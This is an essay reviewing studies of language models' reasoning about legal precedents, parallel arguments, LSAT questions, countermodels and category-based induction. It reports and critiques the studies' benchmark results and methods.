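Zhang and colleagues generated pairs of cases with four factors each and used a solver, a conventional program, to compute the right answers from the rules. They tested six models from mid-2025 on 253 problems for each of three tasks: listing all the distinctions, judging the role of one given distinction, and finding all the significant ones. Five of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the sixth was a version of Qwen3 without this reasoning. The prompts contained the definitions and a worked example, and those for the last two tasks also included the hierarchy.

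| Model | Listing distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

Every model listed distinctions perfectly, a task that means comparing two short lists and checking which side each factor favours. The models began to struggle when they had to decide which differences mattered. Reasoning helped a great deal, as the two versions of Qwen3 show.

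The middle column is hard to interpret because the task's definition doesn't match the printed prompt. Zhang and colleagues define the task as two yes-or-no questions, whether one can emphasise the distinction and whether one can downplay it, and both answers must be right. But the prompt they print contains only one question, whether the distinction is significant. Guessing would score 25 per cent on two questions and 50 per cent on one, so Qwen3 without reasoning did about as well as guessing if the test used two questions, and clearly worse if it used one.

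### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as a collapse and attribute it to the difficulty of combining several steps. But a model scores on the last task only if its set has no missing or extra distinctions. If a model judges each distinction correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ, so even a fairly reliable model will often make at least one mistake.

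Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions between them. If the factors were drawn at random, the average would be about 3.4, and the one problem Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail has four. The next table shows how often each model should get a whole set right, given its accuracy on a single distinction.

| Model | One distinction | Expected with four | Expected with eight | Actual |
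|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 72% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 54% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 79% | 38% | 15% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 35% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 18% | 3% | 11% |

If a model has four distinctions to judge and must get every one right, compounding errors account for about nine-tenths of the drop in accuracy for Qwen3 and Gemini Flash, three-quarters for gpt-oss-120b and half for Gemini Pro. They explain less than a third of the drop for GPT-5. It would have to judge about 18 distinctions, more than twice the maximum possible, for compounding alone to lower its accuracy from 92 to 23 per cent. Overlooked distinctions can't explain GPT-5's errors either, if it lists distinctions as reliably here as it did in the first task.

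The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model's mistakes cluster in the same problems, it should get more whole sets right than the predictions in the table, which would make GPT-5's drop even harder to explain. But the single distinctions may have been easier than those in the full sets. With four distinctions to judge, an accuracy of about 70 per cent on each would produce GPT-5's score.

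The rules are another possible source of error. In the worked example, Zhang and colleagues look for a substitute factor in the current case, but they instruct the models to look in "the other case", which for that distinction is the precedent. Both versions give the same result for Company A but can give different results in other cases. If the solver differed from the instructions in this way, some answers marked wrong would have followed the instructions correctly.

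Still, at least some of the errors are real. In the problem discussed in detail, gpt-oss-120b labeled a distinction significant because it found no support in the precedent for the plaintiff on the issue of improper means. The defendant's use of invasive techniques did provide that support, but the model missed that path through the hierarchy. Qwen3, after repeated, wordy checks, found a substitute for another distinction and correctly dismissed it.

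The exact-match score is also stricter than a critic usually needs. A lawyer who finds one of two significant distinctions has broken the analogy but would score zero, the same as a lawyer who finds neither. A lawyer who adds a harmless difference to a significant one would also score zero, though this is a milder fault than missing both significant distinctions. Zhang and colleagues report no results for lawyers to compare with the reported scores.

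### Longer reasoning on wrong answers

The title *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* refers to the length of the models' reasoning, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When judging one distinction, GPT-5 used on average 45 per cent more tokens for wrong answers (4,456) than for right ones (3,081). Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b also wrote more when they were wrong, in both of the harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern consistent, but Gemini Pro wrote slightly less when it was wrong, and for Gemini Flash the difference on the last task was negligible.

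This does not show that longer reasoning causes errors, because harder problems probably lead models both to write more and to make more mistakes. A fair test would give a model the same problem with different limits on its reasoning. The study comes closest to this when it compares the two versions of Qwen3, and the version that reasoned did far better.

The models of late 2026 would probably score higher, because these problems require applying stated rules to a diagram, and models have improved quickly at working through such rules, as they did with scrambled alphabets. It is less clear whether a higher score would mean they are better at ordinary argument. The cases are synthetic and all concern one area of American law. They also come with the relevant facts already chosen and the side each one supports already decided, whereas someone who objects to the comparison between a household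 and a state has to work that out alone.

### Arguments from precedents that share nothing

A model that writes arguments can also invent facts, leave out important ones, or argue from a precedent that provides no basis for an argument. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, tested for all three errors. In May 2025, the researchers had eight models write HYPO's three steps for synthetic trade-secret cases. Each model received a current case and two precedents as lists of factors. GPT-4.1 then extracted the factors that each argument mentioned, and the researchers compared them with the original lists.

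The models rarely invented factors. When the cases shared factors, every model's false attributions amounted to less than 10 per cent of the factors supplied, and GPT-4o's to less than 1 per cent in the standard version. Omissions were much more common. GPT-4o mentioned 85 per cent of the available factors in the standard version, while GPT-4o-mini mentioned 42 per cent. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers counted every factor in all three cases, and a good lawyer would leave some out. But some omissions weakened the argument. Llama-3-8B, for example, failed to mention that its client, unlike the plaintiff in the precedent, had put confidentiality restrictions on disclosures to outsiders.

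In the last test, the current case shared no factors with either precedent. The prompt told the models to state this and stop. GPT-4o did so in 87 per cent of the 30 problems, Qwen-QWQ-32B in 57 per cent and Llama-4-Maverick in 50 per cent. Llama-3-70B stopped in one problem, and three other models never stopped. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B noted in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases shared no factors, then claimed that they shared two.

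Most of these models had produced a false analogy on request. Many of the facts in their arguments were correct, and GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick still attributed very few factors to the wrong case. Checking each fact against the files might therefore reveal no error, because the fault lay in the claim that the facts made the cases alike. The models failed to decline the request to write an argument, but they may still have recognized that the cases had nothing in common.

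Dividing the work among several models does not seem to solve such problems. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) compares single models with groups of models that take on set roles, including a version of the three-step argument. The extra model calls did not seem to improve the reasoning.

### From lists of factors to ordinary cases

In a court case, someone has to find the factors in testimony and contracts. Zhang and Ashley tested whether small open models represent CATO's factors when reading short stories about business disputes. Their probes detected almost perfectly whether a passage contained a given factor, for all 26 factors. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did about as well. The factors could be identified from wording alone, so the result does not show that the models represented the legal ideas behind them.

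*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 239 citations of earlier cases in real American judgments. The models were asked how the later court had treated the precedent, for example whether it had overruled it, criticised it, or limited or distinguished it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on this five-way choice, was right 79 per cent of the time. It found 80 per cent of the precedents that a court had limited or distinguished, and when it gave that answer it was right 95 per cent of the time, though giving the same answer for every citation would have been right 65 per cent of the time. The models also saw the paragraphs in which the court discussed the precedent, so they only had to recognise that a judge had drawn a distinction, which is much easier than finding one.

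*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used real legal texts to repeat an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska should apply to a car accident. GPT-5 followed the law in every run, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. It also ignored differences that should not matter, such as whether a party was a paramedic or a drug dealer. A critic of analogies must also find the difference that does matter, but this was largely done in advance, because the governing law pointed either to the place of the accident or to the state where both parties lived. The judges' score may exaggerate their errors, since one of the two legal tests leaves room for discretion.

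Choosing the right source may be harder for models than arguing from it. *LegalScope* (2026) tested models on real Chinese cases in seven areas of law. In every area, their average score was lower for the relevance of the authorities they cited than for the validity of their arguments. In tort, which includes negligence, they scored 67.7 for relevance and 72.4 for validity. The two scales measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive. A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested three set-ups on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Two were right exactly as often as a rule that always answers "violation", and the third was right in one more case, yet the quality of their reasoning differed markedly.

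### Past cases and the newest models

The most recent evidence concerns refunds and warranties. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a company's written policy, a new request and three nearly identical past requests. In one example, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request is a close call.

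One earlier guest had complained about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, another about hot water that ran out because they had left the tap running for an hour, and a third about a problem they reported three weeks after leaving, without evidence. If the company refused all three, a lawyer could easily distinguish them from the new request, because the first defect was more trivial, the second guest had caused the problem, and the third had complained too late. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases, and in none when it saw these refusals. Across 65 close calls, seeing refusals of this kind lowered its approval rate from 51.5 to 32.1 per cent.

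Yao and colleagues then changed only the recorded decisions in the past cases. Marking them "approve" instead of "deny" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points. The same change raised the rate by 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Telling DeepSeek to disregard past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points.

The researchers found no tendency to copy the outcome of a similar case in GPT-6.1 Terra or in the two largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. This doesn't prove that these models distinguished the cases, because a model that ignored all recorded decisions and applied only the policy would give the same result.

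Even with the decisions removed, the facts of the past cases influenced all six Claude and GPT models. Their approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal. DeepSeek's explanations for the hot-water request suggest why. It called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience when the past cases involved guests who had no water at all, but a significant one when they involved trivial complaints. When the past cases differed from the request only on the point in dispute, the effect was largest in Opus and Sol, at about 41 points each. Yao and colleagues chose close calls, where a small influence can change the decision, so the effects would probably be smaller for clearer requests.

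## Arguments that share a form

When an argument seems wrong but the mistake is hard to name, a critic can offer a parallel argument, which has the same form but a different subject. The critic chooses one with true premises and a plainly false conclusion. If both arguments work in the same way, the original is no better than the parallel one.

### Refuting one argument with another

Suppose an analyst argues as follows:

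1. If a state is heading for default, investors demand higher interest on its bonds.
2. Investors are demanding higher interest on this state's bonds.
3. So this state is heading for default.

A critic replies with a parallel argument: if Paris is in Italy, it is in Europe; Paris is in Europe; so Paris is in Italy. Both arguments have the form "if p, then q; q; so p", which logicians call affirming the consequent. A form is valid only if no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument about Paris is enough to prove this form invalid. The state may still default, even though the critic has refuted the argument that it will. Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, stresses that the method refutes an argument but leaves open whether its conclusion is true.

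The method also works on arguments that are not meant to be conclusive. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, discusses an argument by the writer Norman Podhoretz. He claimed that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts began by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all addicts also began by drinking water, so water must lead to heroin too. Podhoretz had inferred a cause from a correlation, and nobody would accept the same inference about water. Govier describes the technique as copying the "core" of an argument and changing the features that don't affect its strength.

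*By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) extends this idea to all arguments by analogy, treating them as arguments about arguments. On this account, Thomson's violinist case compares an argument about the violinist with an argument about the fetus, and if the two share a deep structure, either both are good or both are bad. *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons* (Alhambra, 2022) accepts that analogies compare arguments but objects that the theory has trouble when people must weigh reasons. For example, a promise may be reason enough to go out when you have a cold but not when you have a broken leg, even though the reason is the same in both cases.

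### Copying the wrong form

Every argument has several forms, and a critic who copies the wrong one can seem to refute a good argument. Govier gives an example in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*: the table in the corner is brown; everything brown is not green; so the table is not green. This argument is valid, but replacing each sentence with a single letter gives the form "A; B; so not C", which also fits "the sky is blue; grass is green; so tigers are not carnivorous". The letters leave out the connection between the sentences that made the first argument valid.

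The philosopher Gerald Massey argued from such cases in 1975 that one valid form is enough to prove an argument valid, but proving it invalid from its form requires showing that it has no valid form in any logical system, including those nobody has invented yet. "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" had no known valid form until Donald Davidson translated it as a statement about events. The argument about Paris is clearly bad, because its premises are true and its conclusion is false. By Massey's reasoning, this doesn't prove that the analyst's argument about the bonds is invalid, since that argument might also have another form that is valid.

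Some arguments that affirm the consequent are valid. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, gives one whose conclusion is "either all men are mortal or some men are not mortal". That conclusion cannot be false, so the argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. Bowles replies to Massey that such instances are special cases, and that some forms do make their ordinary instances invalid. Botting, in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, adds that an invalid form can be good reason to think an argument invalid, though not proof. Govier answers that people can often see what an argument depends on before they put it into symbols. These replies leave Massey's logical point largely intact, but a critic in an ordinary dispute needs only good evidence that they have identified the right form.

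The critic may also mistake the kind of argument being made. The analyst may have meant that a coming default best explains the higher interest, much as someone might infer a coming election from a burst of government propaganda. The Paris parallel doesn't refute that argument, because nobody would explain why Paris is in Europe by saying it is in Italy. A better reply would offer another explanation, for example that the central bank had raised interest rates.

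Juthe denies that parallel arguments need to share a logical form. One of his examples starts from an argument that Henry Sidgwick stated but did not endorse: I always have most reason to do what makes me happiest in the long run; I always have most reason to do what morality requires; without a moral government of the universe, the two would sometimes conflict; so there is such a government. J. L. Mackie compared this with the reasoning of a general who must not let the army be wiped out and must not withdraw, because withdrawing would let down allies. The general could not meet both requirements if the enemy were advancing in overwhelming strength, and so concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength.

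The comparison with the general's argument weakens Sidgwick's, even though the general's is invalid and Sidgwick's appears valid. Juthe infers that Sidgwick's argument has a hidden false premise. A simpler explanation is that the comparison undermines the grounds for the first two premises, since nobody can know that happiness and duty always coincide without first knowing what the universe is like.

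### When the parallel is a false analogy

A refutation by parallel argument is itself an argument by analogy, so a relevant difference can defeat it. Heidelberger's reply is open to this objection, because everybody drinks water but not everybody smokes marijuana. Let P(M) be the share of people who have smoked marijuana, P(H) the share who become addicted to heroin, and P(M | H) the share of addicts who have smoked marijuana. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

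P(H | M) / P(H) = P(M | H) / P(M).

The left side compares marijuana smokers' risk of addiction with the average person's. For water, both numbers on the right are 1, so water drinkers have exactly the average risk. But if 95 per cent of addicts and only 20 per cent of all people have smoked marijuana, smokers have 4.75 times the average risk. This would not prove that marijuana causes addiction, because the same circumstances may lead people to both drugs. Still, Heidelberger's reply defeats only the argument that Podhoretz stated, and a defender could repair that argument by adding how few other people smoke marijuana.

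Another of Juthe's examples concerns the argument that moral principles probably do not exist because people cannot agree on them. An opponent replies that people also disagree about the exact heights of mountains, yet mountains still have heights. A defender can answer that surveyors can check a mountain's height independently, but that moral principles allow no such check. If the original argument meant that disagreement counts against something's existence only when no measurement could settle it, this difference is relevant and the parallel fails.

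Audiences may think less of a critic who uses a parallel, even an accurate one. Juthe cites research by Bryan Whaley on replies to the argument that people should not hunt any whales because some species are endangered. One reply compared this to saying that nobody should eat pork because one breed of pig is dying out. Another pointed out that other species are not endangered. Audiences judged the speaker who used the comparison less ethical and less competent.

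### Parallel questions on the LSAT

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students, includes multiple-choice questions about arguments that share a form. A parallel-reasoning question asks which of five arguments follows the same pattern as a given one, and a parallel-flaw question asks which contains the same mistake. The following parallel-flaw question is invented:

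*Most of the town's cyclists wear helmets, and most people who wear helmets have never had a serious accident. So most of the town's cyclists have never had a serious accident.*

- (A) Most of the town's cyclists own a car, and everyone who owns a car pays road tax. So most of the town's cyclists pay road tax.
- (B) Most of the museum's paintings are on loan, and most works on loan belong to private collectors. So most of the museum's paintings belong to private collectors.
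- (C) Most of the choir's singers read music, and most of the choir's singers play the piano. So at least one of them does both.
- (D) Every member of the chess club owns a board. Nadia owns a board. So Nadia is a member of the chess club.
- (E) Most of the town's uninsured drivers are young. So most of the town's young drivers are uninsured.

The answer is B. Both arguments have the form "most As are Bs; most Bs are Cs; so most As are Cs", which fails because the As may be an unusual minority of the Bs. For example, most helmet wearers might be builders with safer habits than the cyclists. A is about the same topic but is valid, because its second premise covers everyone who owns a car. C is also valid, because two majorities of the same group must overlap. D affirms the consequent, and E reverses a claim about most members of a group.

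B has the right form, but it would not persuade anyone who accepted the original, because its conclusion could easily be true. To refute the argument about cyclists, a critic needs something like "most nurses are women, and most women are not nurses, so most nurses are not nurses". Someone taking the test only has to recognise B, whereas a critic has to invent the argument about nurses.

### A perfect score

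In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 163 out of 180 on the LSAT. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models from 2025 on the 77-question April 2025 LSAT, which appeared after the models' training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each missed one, and Ku notes that GPT-5's result still converts to 180.

Ku also used 1,037 questions from ten older tests, which the models might have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Logical Reasoning, the part of the LSAT that contains the parallel questions. Ku could switch off written reasoning, or thinking, only in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

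| Model | April 2025 test | Same test, no thinking | Older tests | Older tests, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 99.1 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | – | 99.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | – | 97.8 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100 | – | 97.8 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 92.0 | – | 92.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54.0 | – | 54.0 | – |
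| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46.0 | – | 57.0 | – |

Ku tried three prompts, including one that told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and to give a reason for eliminating each wrong answer. Ku also shuffled the answer choices and took the majority of five answers. None of this made much difference to the leading models. Removing the thinking lowered their scores, more in Logical Reasoning than in Reading Comprehension. On the older tests, Claude Opus 4 lost about 4 points in Logical Reasoning and almost none in Reading Comprehension.

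Ku concludes that a thinking phase is necessary but not sufficient. Results from the two small models support the claim that it is not sufficient, because these models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and still did badly. But thinking is necessary at most for a near-perfect score, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered at least 88 per cent of the Logical Reasoning questions correctly without it.

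Ku gives no separate results for parallel questions or any other question type. Kimi's perfect run on the April test includes that test's parallel questions, but a single test has only a few. On the older tests, GPT-5 missed 6 of the 633 Logical Reasoning questions and Kimi missed 14. If 40 of those 633 were parallel questions, GPT-5 must have answered at least 85 per cent of them correctly, but Kimi could have answered as few as 65 per cent correctly.

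### Problems built to mislead

Other tests from about the same time produced much lower scores. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested 38 models on 383 problems generated from a theory of human error. According to the theory, people keep several possibilities in mind and drop some too early when new information seems to favour one. For example, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an earlier experiment, 60 per cent of people said yes, but it doesn't follow, because Sally may have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack.

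The models had to say what, if anything, followed from the premises. On average they were right 40.6 per cent of the time, and the best scored 91.7 per cent. Models with higher overall user ratings were not right more often, but a somewhat larger share of their mistakes were ones the theory predicts people will make. Reversing the order of the premises, which doesn't change what follows from them, turned 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's predicted fallacies and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into correct answers. Some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt even without the reversal.

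Richardson and colleagues kept only problems for which the theory predicted a fallacy, so these scores are not general error rates. The newest models date from early 2025, and those that could reason before answering were limited to 2,400 tokens. Still, the study shows that models can do well on ordinary questions and still make systematic mistakes on problems designed to provoke them.

### Believable conclusions

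A parallel argument works partly because its conclusion is hard to believe. Many people would accept the argument about cyclists, whose conclusion sounds reasonable, but reject the one about nurses, although it has the same form. Psychologists call this the content effect. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the tendency to accept inferences whose conclusions fit one's beliefs and reject those whose conclusions do not, whether or not the inferences are valid. Someone who reasons this way may also reject a valid argument with a false premise, such as "all birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly".

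Language models make the same mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes an experiment from 2024 in which models chose between plausible and implausible conclusions and favoured the plausible ones regardless of validity. A shared competition in 2026 tried to separate the two. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, its 960 syllogisms (short arguments such as the one about penguins) were balanced between valid and invalid, believable and unbelievable. If CE is the size of a system's content effect, its score is

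accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

so a system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, while an effect of 1 cuts the score by about 41 per cent. A model that relied on believability could reject a critic's parallel and still accept the original argument, without noticing that they stand or fall together.

### Constructing a counterexample

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested whether models that judge validity well can also show why an argument is invalid. In one task, a model chose which of six conclusions followed from some premises. In another, it received an invalid argument and had to construct a countermodel, a tiny imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

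One of their examples has the premises "everything that is F is G" and "a is G", and the conclusion "a is F". For a minimal parallel argument, suppose the world contains only two objects, 0 and 1. Let only 0 be F, let both be G, and let a be the name of 1. Both premises are true, because the only F is also a G and 1 is a G. But 1 is not an F, so the conclusion is false.

Rabern and colleagues tested nine models, using the commercial ones in July and August 2025. GPT-4o judged validity correctly in 87 per cent of problems but built a correct countermodel in only 10 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96 and 13 per cent. Across all nine models, most of the failed countermodels were properly written but did not show the argument to be invalid, usually because they made a premise false.

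Qwen3-32B was the exception, scoring 97 per cent on validity and 89 per cent on countermodels. It wrote about seven and a half times as much reasoning as the others, which suggests that their weakness came from answering too quickly rather than from a fixed limit of language models. The reasoning models of late 2026 would probably do much better than GPT-4o. But the result is still a reason not to infer one skill from the other.

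The models did about equally well when the sentences used nonsense words, such as "a borogove snicker-snacked a tove". Rabern and colleagues take this as evidence that the models did not rely on meaning. But the result doesn't rule out the content effect, because the English sentences described events that people have no strong beliefs about, such as a human chasing a donkey.

### Accepting bad counterexamples

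A critic also has to recognise when a counterexample fails. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one model give a counterexample to a definition and another repair the definition, over repeated rounds. For the definition "a game is an activity done for fun", a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it is a good counterexample, because poker is still a game.

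Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics judged 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the model judged them too. The people accepted 32 per cent on average, while the model accepted 60 per cent. About 204 of the people's 300 judgments were rejections, and the model accepted the counterexample in 96 of those, or 47 per cent. It rejected the counterexample in only 12 of the roughly 96 judgments where a person had accepted it. One disputed counterexample, to a later definition of a game, was children's make-believe without fixed rules. The model accepted it, but four of the five people said that make-believe without rules is not a game.

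The people often disagreed with one another, so a counterexample that one of them rejected may still have been good. The model was also judging its own work, and it might be stricter with someone else's. Even so, its errors were mostly on the lenient side. A model this lenient would accept many failed refutations and so mistake sound definitions or arguments for flawed ones.

Stronger models can find counterexamples in mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026) examines models' attempts to settle randomly chosen conjectures and reports that some of the counterexamples were trivial cases that the mathematicians may have meant to exclude. One was a graph with a single point, which the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". This refutes the conjecture as written but may leave the intended claim unrefuted, much as the reply about water does not refute the repaired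 argument about marijuana.

### From multiple choice to open argument

A near-perfect LSAT score is good evidence that a model can recognise which of several ready-made arguments shares a form or a flaw. The April 2025 questions were new to the models, and shuffling the choices hardly changed the results, so neither memory nor a bias toward certain answer letters explains the scores. Correct answers also tend to come with good reasons. Ku had a small model's written reasoning graded on whether it judged each of the five choices correctly and for the official reason. Reasoning that led to the right answer averaged 0.89 out of 1, and the rest averaged 0.47. Half the points are for the judgments, which explains some of the gap, but a score of 0.89 still requires the official reason for about four choices in five.

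LSAT examiners, however, do much of a critic's work by writing arguments whose form is clear and guaranteeing that exactly one choice matches. In an open dispute, a critic has to work out what the other person meant, decide which features the argument depends on, and find a parallel whose premises the other person will accept. Ku also cautions that performance may differ when models have to write their own answers. The results on countermodels and definitions lend this some support, although they come from older models and tasks other than arguments by analogy.

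A direct test would give models everyday arguments, some sound and some flawed, and ask for a refuting parallel only where one exists. Judges would then check whether the parallel's premises are true and its conclusion false, and whether a defender of the original argument could point to a relevant difference. A model that answered Podhoretz with the argument about water should lose marks on the last check unless it also mentioned that everybody drinks water.

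## Arguments from one category to another

Many everyday analogies compare whole categories. "It worked in rats, so it will work in people" applies a drug response seen in one species, the source, to another, the target. Psychologists call inferring that one category has a property because another has it category-based induction. When people hear that robins have sesamoid bones, they are much more likely to expect the same of sparrows than of whales. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce their study of language models, *Latent Taxonomies*.

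Experimenters choose properties like sesamoid bones because few people know anything about them, so people have to judge by how the categories relate to each other. In the rat argument, by contrast, a pharmacologist knows something about how the drug works, and that knowledge can matter more than how closely rats resemble people overall.

### Similarity and coverage

An influential model of these judgments comes from Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction* (1990). Their similarity-coverage model combines two quantities. Similarity is how much the premise categories resemble the conclusion category. Coverage is how well the premise categories represent the smallest category that contains both them and the conclusion. For robins and sparrows that category is birds, and for robins and whales it is animals. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans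 and large language models*, write the model as

strength(P → c) = α · max sim(p, c) + (1 − α) · (1/|C|) · Σ max sim(p, x).

P is the set of premise categories, c is the conclusion category, and C is the smallest category containing them all, with |C| members. Each maximum is the similarity to the most similar premise p, the sum is over every member x of C, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If the conclusion is about all of C, the strength equals the coverage.

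Suppose that there are only four kinds of bird, that α is 0.5, and that the similarities are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| | Robin | Sparrow | Eagle | Ostrich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ostrich | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Robins' coverage of birds is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65, so the argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775. The same method gives the other values.

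| Argument | Similarity | Coverage | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins, so sparrows | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
| Robins, so ostriches | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.425 |
| Robins, so all birds | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ostriches, so all birds | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Robins and sparrows, so all birds | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Robins and ostriches, so all birds | – | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A fact about robins supports a conclusion about all birds better than a fact about ostriches does, because robins are more typical birds. A fact about both robins and ostriches supports it better than one about robins and sparrows, because sparrows are too similar to robins to add much. Psychologists call these the typicality and diversity effects. The argument from robins to whales is weak because robins are unlike whales and don't represent animals as a whole well.

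Adding a premise can weaken an argument, an effect called non-monotonicity. Inferring that bees have a property because flies have it involves only the category of insects. If the premises also include orangutans, the inference involves the category of animals, which flies and orangutans cover poorly.

### Robins, ostriches and all birds

In the second table, "robins, so all birds" is stronger than "robins, so ostriches". Many people make the same judgment, which psychologists call the inclusion fallacy. The model produces this judgment whenever the premise category is less similar to the specific category in the conclusion than it is, on average, to members of the whole category. If s is the similarity and v the coverage, the strength of the specific argument, αs + (1 − α)v, is less than that of the general argument, v, exactly when s is less than v, for any positive α.

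As a judgment of probability, this ordering is impossible. If all birds have sesamoid bones, then ostriches have them, so there is no way for the first claim to be true and the second false. Whatever one has learned about robins,

P(all birds | robins) ≤ P(ostriches | robins).

There is a partial defence, because an argument can be strong in more than one sense. Suppose you at first give robins and ostriches a 10 per cent chance each of having the property, both together 4 per cent, and all birds 2 per cent. Once you learn that robins have it, the probability rises to 40 per cent for ostriches and 20 per cent for all birds. The claim about ostriches is still more probable, but it has become only four times as likely as before, while the claim about all birds has become ten times as likely. Someone asked which claim the evidence helped more could reasonably choose all birds if they compare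 ratios, although ostriches gained more in percentage points. Osherson and colleagues define a strong argument as one whose premises engender belief in its conclusion, which could refer either to how probable the conclusion ends up or to how much its probability rises.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against people

Han and colleagues tested eleven such effects on people and on two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4. They wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. They analysed the answers of 110 people. The table shows in how many of the three domains people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each significantly preferred the argument that the theory predicts.

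| Effect | Predicted preference | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins, bluejays → sparrows, over geese | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Typicality | Robins → birds, over penguins → birds | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Specificity | Bluejays, falcons → birds, over animals | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| More premises, whole category | Sparrows, eagles, hawks → birds, over the same without hawks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| More premises, one member | Pigs, wolves, foxes → gorillas, over the same without foxes | 0 | 3 | 1 |
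| Diversity, whole category | Hippos, hamsters → mammals, over hippos, rhinos | 0 | 2 | 0 (1 reversed) |
| Diversity, one member | Lions, giraffes → rabbits, over lions, tigers | 0 | 0 | 0 (1 reversed) |
| Non-monotonicity, whole category | Crows, peacocks → birds, over the same with rabbits | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 | 3 |
| Non-monotonicity, one member | Flies → bees, over flies, orangutans | 0 | 0 (3 reversed) | 2 |
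| Asymmetry | Mice → bats, over bats → mice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins → birds, over robins → ostriches | 0 | 0 (1 reversed) | 1 |

GPT-3.5 seems to have responded mostly to superficial features, such as which argument came first. Han and colleagues had earlier shown it each pair of arguments in both orders and found similarity, typicality and specificity effects. GPT-4 matched people on the simpler effects, though the researchers had tried four prompts and reported the one that worked best for GPT-4.

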